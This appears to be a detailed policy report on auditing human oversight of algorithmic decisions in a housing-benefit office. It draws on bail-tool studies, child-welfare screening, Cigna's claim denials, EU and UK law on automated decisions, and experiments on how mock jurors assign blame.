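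An office with similar results would be wrong to abolish overrides, because it would lose the judgment of its best caseworkers. It would also be wrong to rank caseworkers on a few weeks of data. A caseworker whose true override rate is 10% will average four overrides in 40 claims, but could easily make anywhere from one to eight. Comparisons are fairest when the software assigns claims at random, so that nobody gets all the difficult ones.

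Comparisons between groups also need similar cases. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright's study of bail in Kentucky, found that a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. But judges differed in how far they followed the recommendations, and Albright reports that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed this effect, because it came from how judges responded to the recommendations. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' use of the scores worsened existing racial disparities.

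### Cases with known answers

Planted cases, such as the false matches suggested for the quick queue, directly test whether reviewers catch errors. The fault in Allegheny County's program accidentally created a similar test. The program labelled some high-scoring calls "mandatory", so workers needed a supervisor's approval to close them without an investigation. The fault put this label on some calls that should not have had it. Workers sent 66% of all labelled calls for investigation, but only 57% of the wrongly labelled ones.

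Workers were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they referred almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher to investigators, and around 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the referred calls that had been scored too low, compared with 15% of the other referred calls.

De-Arteaga and colleagues take these results as an argument for keeping people involved. The evidence supports this well when scores were too low, but more than half of the wrongly labelled calls still led to an investigation. Some of those investigations may have been justified, because a "wrong" score here means one that differs from the corrected program's output. Unlike many reviewers, the workers could consult the original data and the details of the call, and they had done the job before the program existed. The study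 does not show how people who have always worked with a score would perform.

If caseworkers learn to recognise planted cases, the catch rate will rise without any improvement on real claims. An office can reduce this risk by basing the planted cases on old claims that turned out to be false matches, with the personal details changed.

### How many records to sample

Auditors who reconstruct a sample of records often want to know what a clean result proves. If a proportion *p* of all records is defective, the chance of finding no defects in a random sample of 60 is (1 − *p*)^60. That chance is 5% when

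p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049.

If an auditor samples 60 records and finds no defects, the defect rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. In an office that handles 400 flagged claims a week, or 20,800 a year, that could mean about 1,000 defective records a year. A single defect in the sample raises the upper limit on the defect rate to nearly 8%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the auditor would need 299 records without a defect.

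Small groups need their own samples. If one claim in five involves a possible namesake, a sample of 60 will include about 12 such claims. Even if all 12 records are clean, that is compatible with a defect rate of up to 22% among these claimants, who are the most likely to lose their rent by mistake.

The auditor, not the office, should draw the sample. It should come from the payment system and the matching program's list of flagged claims rather than the decision log, which may be incomplete.

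### Outcomes that the decision hides

Judging decisions by their results can be misleading because a decision often determines which results anyone sees. Later checks can expose a wrong continuation, but a wrong suspension usually stays hidden unless the claimant appeals. Suspensions therefore look safer than they are when judged by known errors. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*.

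Appeals check only some decisions. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, according to documents ProPublica saw. A congressional letter to Cigna, quoted by ProPublica, cited a figure of about 80% for appealed denials that were overturned, which came from requests for approval before treatment. The letter used this figure to suggest that PxDx leaves patients paying bills the insurer owes. If both figures applied to the same 100 denials, five people would appeal and four would win. The other 95 denials would go untested, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 80% is a poor guide to the rest.

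Bail decisions have the same problem. In some cases in the Utah trial, the judge did not see the tool and set cash bail although the tool favoured release. Of the defendants in these cases, 14.0% were arrested for a new offence within two years. This rate cannot show whether the judges were right, because many different mixtures of defendants could produce it. Some would have been rearrested whichever decision the judge made, and some would not have been rearrested in either case. Bail may also have prevented some offences and, by disrupting people's lives, caused others.

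Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomisation avoids part of the difficulty. Suppose a benefits office randomly assigns 2,000 claims to two equal groups and shows caseworkers the model's recommendation in only one. Caseworkers can only continue or suspend each claim. The office later learns the truth about every claim it continued but none it suspended.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
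|---|---|---|
| Continued, correctly | 600 | 570 |
| Continued, wrongly | 60 | 50 |
| Suspended, truth unknown | 340 | 380 |

Let *V* be the number of claimants in each group who should keep their benefit. Nobody knows *V*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both. The wrong suspensions are the valid claims that the office did not continue, so total errors are

hidden: (V − 600) + 60 = V − 540

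shown: (V − 570) + 50 = V − 520.

The group decided with the recommendation shown had 20 more errors than the other group, whatever *V* is. The office still does not know the total number of errors in either group, and with 1,000 claims in each, a difference of 20 could easily be due to chance. The method also requires that claimants do not know which group they are in, because knowing might change how they behave.

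In Dane County, researchers using this method found no significant improvement in judges' decisions when the judges saw the tool. They also estimated that following the tool automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than leaving the decisions to judges.

Imai and colleagues also used the Utah data to estimate what would have happened if each judge had decided differently. This works only if the researchers know everything that influenced both the judge's choice and the outcome, an assumption that is usually hard to defend. Utah's judges, however, made these decisions from files, without a hearing. The researchers obtained the files, including the police officers' sworn statements, and this complete record of what the judges saw made the analysis credible.

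How well joint decisions rate depends on values as well as data. Judges who saw the tool set cash bail less often, so their decisions rate better the more harm the evaluator attributes to unnecessary bail. An auditor of benefit suspensions would also have to choose how to weigh a lost tenancy against an overpayment, and should publish those weights with the result.

A benefits office can check whose wages appear in a payroll entry, whereas nobody can observe how a defendant jailed by a court would have behaved if released. The office can investigate a random sample of suspended claims as thoroughly as if each claimant had appealed, and restore the payments it should not have stopped. A few cases will remain unresolved because the claimant has moved away, possibly as a result of the suspension. The auditor should report these separately and not count those suspensions as correct.

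### Who should audit, and with what access

Neither the model's supplier nor the managers who bought it should lead an audit, because a bad result would reflect on them. An outside auditor is more independent but knows less about how claims work, so it is reasonable to divide the audit between an outsider and someone who has that knowledge.

| Who | What they examine | What they need |
|---|---|---|
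| A team within the office that handles no claims | Weekly signals, planted cases, routine reconstructions | Decision records, saved screens, source documents |
| The public audit office | A yearly random sample, suspended claims, the internal team's own work | All of that, plus payment data, lists of flagged and unflagged claims, and a working copy of each model version |
| The claimant or an adviser | Their own case | A readable record, the documents and rule behind the decision, and somebody who can answer questions |

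The public audit office needs the power to have sampled claims reinvestigated as well as access to documents, because with documents alone it can only compare records with other records. It should also be able to speak to caseworkers without their managers present, since staff may know that a supposedly three-minute review usually takes 20 seconds. Most of this work does not require claimants' names, so the office can replace them with codes and disclose a claimant's identity only when the auditor has to contact that person.

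The real audits show how much auditors depend on cooperation. Allegheny County disclosed its fault, and Utah's courts gave researchers the files that judges had used. In the Cigna case, the public learned about the 1.2 seconds from internal documents reporters obtained. The patients' lawyers had to sue for more, and by August 2026, three years after the suit began, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The trial is set for 30 November 2027. An office can spare its auditors that wait by writing their access into the contract before buying the model, including the right to run old versions after the supplier withdraws them.

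## Legal duties and who answers for the decision

A contract can give auditors access to records, but the law already requires some of those records to exist, or soon will. The law also affects who takes the blame when a joint decision goes wrong, and people who expect to be blamed may make and document decisions differently.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for *high-risk* systems. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, includes in this category some systems that affect access to essential public services. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits. The model in the housing-benefit case would almost certainly count as high-risk if the office were in the EU.

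The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. These include the times of use and the identity of the people who verified a match. A log with the score of 0.62, the time and the model version might therefore satisfy Article 12 without showing what the caseworker chose or why.

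*Article 19* (activeMind.legal's copy) and *Article 26* (the Commission's text) require the supplier and the office to each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for a benefits claim. If the office deleted its logs on that schedule, those for a decision made on 2 December would survive until early June. They would still exist when the claimant complained in March, but would be gone before a claimant who learned of a problem in July could ask for them.

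Article 14, which covers the interface, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. An on-screen warning would be the easiest way to comply, but awareness alone may not change much when a caseworker has three minutes per claim. The supplier does not control that workload. Article 26 requires the office to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it does not mention time.

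The office must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. *Article 86* gives them a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A suspended payment would probably meet this test, but a letter asking for a payslip might not. To explain the AI's role accurately, the office needs a record showing that the program flagged the claim but the caseworker never saw the 0.62.

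Most of these duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed those in Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. High-risk systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. An office that buys its model in 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore have more than two extra years to comply.

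Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter that the amendment did not postpone. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, as the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) shows. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

### When human review does not count

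The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions based *solely* on automated processing. An organisation can avoid that restriction by involving a person, so it matters how much that person has to do.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case about Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed over suspected fraud. A lower court had accepted that the decisions were not solely automated because a specialist team had reviewed them. The appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had, and the reviewers had not spoken to the drivers before closing the accounts. Part of Uber's problem was a lack of evidence that its reviewers had done anything substantial.

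A separate complaint led the Dutch data protection authority to fine Uber a much larger sum, €824,990,000, in August 2026, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). CNIL, the French regulator, had received the complaint from a human rights group representing more than 170 drivers. According to the account of the decision in Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026), software temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud and permanently removed some with low ratings. The authority also found that Uber had failed to tell drivers about the automated decisions. Uber is appealing, and says that people are now involved and that drivers can challenge a deactivation.

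Hennis, a consultant, suggests that a reviewer needs authority to reach a different result, the specific reasons a person was flagged, and enough time, training and standing to disagree. He adds that an organisation can buy software and documentation from a supplier but remains responsible for the review itself. These tests are sensible, but he also suggests that reviewers should disagree often enough to prove their authority. That test is less reliable, because a low override rate may just mean that the advice is good.

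In the UK, the same distinction now determines which safeguards a person gets. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted Articles 22A to 22D into the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, and they have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

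The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone assessing a decision to consider how far it relied on profiling, and it allows ministers to specify cases that do or do not count. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that involvement must be active, not token. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, reviewers should have real authority, understand the system and be able to override it under the regulator's March 2026 draft guidance. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations apply the requirement inconsistently.

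Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local councils, notes that human review has two legal roles. It helps determine whether a decision was solely automated, and data protection law can require it. Because of the first role, Article 22C gives a claimant all four safeguards if software suspends her rent, but none if a caseworker suspends it after a meaningful review. An office thus has a reason to describe every review as meaningful. But if a caseworker approves a suspension in ten seconds, the office may owe the claimant safeguards it never provided. The simplest way to avoid this is to give the four safeguards to everyone whose payment stops.

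### The duty to inquire

Ordinary public law still gives some protection to claimants whom Article 22C does not cover. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that English courts should apply the *Tameside* duty, named after a 1976 House of Lords decision, to officials who act on AI advice.

A newly elected council in Tameside wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils in very little time. The education secretary ordered it to adopt the previous council's plan for comprehensive schools instead, partly because teachers had threatened not to help with selection. He never established whether the council could run a reasonable selection without them. He lost the case, in which Lord Diplock said that courts should ask whether the decision-maker asked the right question and took reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

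The duty to investigate before making a decision is fairly weak. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that public bodies mostly decide for themselves how much to investigate. A court intervenes only if no reasonable body could have thought it had enough information. In 2019 the Court of Appeal added that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is that the official has the relevant facts.

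In a payroll mismatch, the caseworker has to establish whose wages these are, and requesting a payslip is a reasonable step. The office would have a much weaker defence if the caseworker suspended payment because the name and birth date matched, when the same screen showed different insurance numbers.

Huq would extend the inquiry to the AI system itself. The more an authority relies on a recommendation, the more it should know about how suitable and reliable the system is. A caseworker cannot test a model between claims, so the office would have to, for example by measuring how often the model is wrong about namesakes. Huq thinks the existing legal standard can accommodate this, because information about reliability may be essential to a rational decision. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq discusses, doubts that the standard is demanding enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens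 fundamental rights. Huq's position requires less change to the law but gives a claimant little help if a court decides the office's limited tests were not irrational.

### Rules in the United States

The US has no general equivalent of these laws, but some federal and state rules define what a human reviewer must be able to do. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, such as AI that reads scans.

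Under this condition, a program that displays a recommendation without its basis may need approval as a device, but the clinician is not required to look at that basis. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to treat software that gave a single specific recommendation as outside the exemption, partly because of automation bias. In January 2026 it relaxed this position for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate.

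A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on, for example, someone's access to government benefits. Agencies have to test such systems before using them, train the people who operate them and offer a way to appeal. A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so adding a reviewer does not remove these safeguards, although it can remove those in Article 22C.

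California's privacy regulations have the most concrete definition of human involvement. Businesses must follow them from January 2027 when they use automated technology for significant decisions. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the business must follow the rules for automated decisions. The regulations do not cover a public benefits office, but it would do well to borrow the definition. Of the three requirements, a job description can show only that the reviewer has authority. To show that the reviewer analysed the information, the office needs a record of what they opened and which facts they relied on.

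A separate California law, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed professional, rather than AI, to decide whether a health insurer may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. The law would not by itself stop a doctor from signing refusals in batches, so the signature's value again depends on evidence that the doctor reviewed each case.

### Reasons written afterwards

A court judging a decision usually considers the reasons that led to it, not better ones written for the hearing. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the US Supreme Court reviewed the government's attempt to end a programme that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the country as children. The department's main reason in 2017 was that the programme was unlawful. In 2018, after a court had found that explanation inadequate, a new secretary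 wrote a memorandum with further reasons.

The Supreme Court voted five to four not to consider the new reasons. An agency can later expand on its original reason, or make a new decision for new reasons and follow the required procedure. It cannot defend the old decision with reasons it did not give at the time. The majority explained that this rule lets affected people respond to the real grounds, gives the public confidence that the reasons are not just convenient for a lawsuit, and spares courts from reviewing reasons that keep changing.

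Justice Kavanaugh disagreed on this point. In his view, the rule existed to stop lawyers from inventing justifications in court, and a memorandum from the head of the department was different. He also thought that making the department issue the same decision again would waste time. That objection is fair when everyone knows what the second decision will be, but weaker when the affected person could have produced evidence against the new reason.

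English courts are also cautious about reasons given after a decision. In the *Ermakov* case in 1995, a council in London refused to house a family, then gave a different reason after the family went to court. The Court of Appeal would not let the council rely on the new reason, holding that later evidence can clarify a reason but should not normally replace it.

These cases concern public bodies and do not prescribe a form of record, but they show why the office should store the caseworker's reason before a suspension takes effect, with the time and the evidence then on screen. If the employer later supplies a fact that justifies stopping the payment, the office should make a new decision and record it separately. It should never ask a language model to write the missing reasons for an old file, because even if they were persuasive and accurate about the claim, they would not be the reasons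 anyone had acted on.

### The moral crumple zone

Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* summarises the final statement of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, which concluded that an AI has no legal personality and so cannot be liable when a decision causes harm. An employer cannot be vicariously liable for an AI's actions as it can for an employee's, but it could be vicariously liable if an employee negligently misuses AI. The person named in the decision record is therefore an obvious starting point for a claim.

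The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the risk this creates a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system may take the blame for an outcome they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light in the control room went off, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light going off meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts emphasised the mistakes the operators made, but the interface had also given them a misleading picture of the plant.

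Caseworker 17 could end up in the same position. Suppose an office shows the caseworker only the matching name and birth date, allows three minutes for review, and records the caseworker's approval of a suspension. If the wages belong to somebody else, the log will identify the caseworker but not the manager who set the time limit or the designer who left out the insurance number. Elish's argument is a reason to find out how much control the reviewer had before assigning blame, but it does not excuse a reviewer who had the evidence and ignored it.

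### What mock jurors think

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects blame in a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*. They asked 1,334 US adults to read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. They randomly assigned participants different accounts of the AI's role, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who said no, which the researchers treated as siding with the patient.

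| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Compared with using no AI, disagreeing with a correct AI raised the share who sided against the radiologist by 16.6 percentage points for the brain bleed and 13.5 points for the cancer. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong gave no significant protection. Knowing that half of the AI's alarms were false removed the extra blame for disagreeing in the brain bleed case, but knowing the error rates made no significant difference in the cancer case.

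A later experiment by members of the same team varied whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result. About three-quarters of mock jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result available. Just over half did when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. The radiologist missed the bleed in both cases, so an independent first judgment may protect people from blame even if it does not make them more accurate.

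An earlier study suggests that jurors treat some kinds of disagreement differently from others. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 US adults to judge physicians who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. Physicians reduced their risk of blame by accepting advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give unusual care brought no similar protection.

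These participants all read short descriptions and answered alone. Real jurors hear from expert witnesses and deliberate with each other, which could make the effects larger or smaller. The stories about radiologists all ended with a missed illness, so the experiments didn't test how people assign blame when a radiologist follows a false alarm and the patient has unnecessary surgery.

### Whether a record protects or exposes

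One view is that careful people should welcome a good record. A caseworker who requested documents because the insurance numbers differed can use the record to prove that this was the reason, even if the wages turn out to be the claimant's and the office has overpaid. Without the record, a manager might see only that the model's output favoured suspension and was correct.

The opposing view is that a record makes the decision-maker easier to criticise. A radiologist who overrides an alarm leaves evidence that they rejected a specific warning. If the patient becomes ill, that evidence looks far worse than it did at the time. Someone who expects this has a reason to follow alarms they think are false, or to avoid writing down their doubts. In the benefits office, staff would be pushed towards suspending benefits, because wrong suspensions come to light less often than overpayments.

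The experiments give some support to both views. A record showing only the disagreement exposed the radiologist to liability, but adding the AI's false alarm rate helped the radiologist in one of the two scenarios, and recording a first reading seems to have helped too. The office can likewise store with each decision the model's error rate as known that day. If half of the model's suspension scores for possible namesakes had been wrong, a later reader would see that a score of 0.62 was a poor reason to stop somebody's rent.

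Hiding the recommendation also protects the caseworker, as long as the record clearly shows that it was hidden. The protection also depends on who reads the record, since even professionals judge care more harshly after a bad outcome, as the anaesthetists did in the 1991 experiment.

### Naming an owner and protecting objectors

Rikard Rosenbacke and three co-authors apply the protective view to companies that build the most advanced AI. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, published in October, propose that every consequential decision, such as releasing a model or letting AI agents run, should have a named owner. The company would write the record before acting on the decision and add the outcome later. It would cover:

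- where the evidence came from;
- any objections raised in advance, and by whom;
- the name of the person responsible for the decision;
- whether anyone could still stop or reverse it;
- the outcome.

An independent supervisor would read the whole record. The public would see a summary with the owner's name, whether anyone had challenged the decision, and the outcome. Only the supervisor would see the objectors' names, so that a junior employee could object without being punished.

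If the company records the objection only after deciding, the record shows that somebody disagreed but not that the disagreement could have changed the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want companies to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. They consider this more informative than the number of decisions stopped, since frequent stops could mean either careful supervision or poor earlier work.

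If a decision went badly wrong, a public review would judge whether the owner had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a reasonable decision with a bad outcome "is defended by its record", but that ignoring a warning without a written reason is not. They compare judging by outcomes alone to rewarding a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They also accept that a record achieves little unless it can lead to consequences such as a correction, compensation or a sanction.

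Naming one person could create another moral crumple zone. The proposal reduces that risk by requiring a senior owner with real authority and by recording the wider chain of evidence and challenge. Whether this works depends on whom the company chooses. A junior manager who signs because the chief executive has already announced a release date would be named as the owner but have no real authority over the decision.

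Keeping objectors anonymous also has limits. If only one engineer understood the fault behind an objection, colleagues would know who had raised it even if the summary left out the name. The supervisor could publish a more general description, but outsiders would then learn less about whether the owner had answered the warning properly. Objectors also need protection within the company, where their managers may already know who they are.

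Companies could start publishing such records before a law requires it. Rosenbacke and colleagues see this as a first step, followed by contracts that let an outside supervisor stop some decisions, and eventually by legislation. They concede that the theories behind the proposal do not establish that it would work. Voluntary publication also lets each company decide which decisions are consequential, so a company could leave out the early choices that made a later release hard to refuse.

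They want organisations that use AI, such as banks, hospitals and ministries, to keep similar records. In the benefits office, caseworker 17 would be responsible for the decision to request documents. The managers who decided to buy the model, to show or hide its recommendation and to allow three minutes for 320 claims should be responsible for those decisions. If a caseworker had warned that three minutes was too short to catch a namesake, the record should include the manager's written answer. A tenant who lost her home after a rushed review could then ask to have that answer examined.
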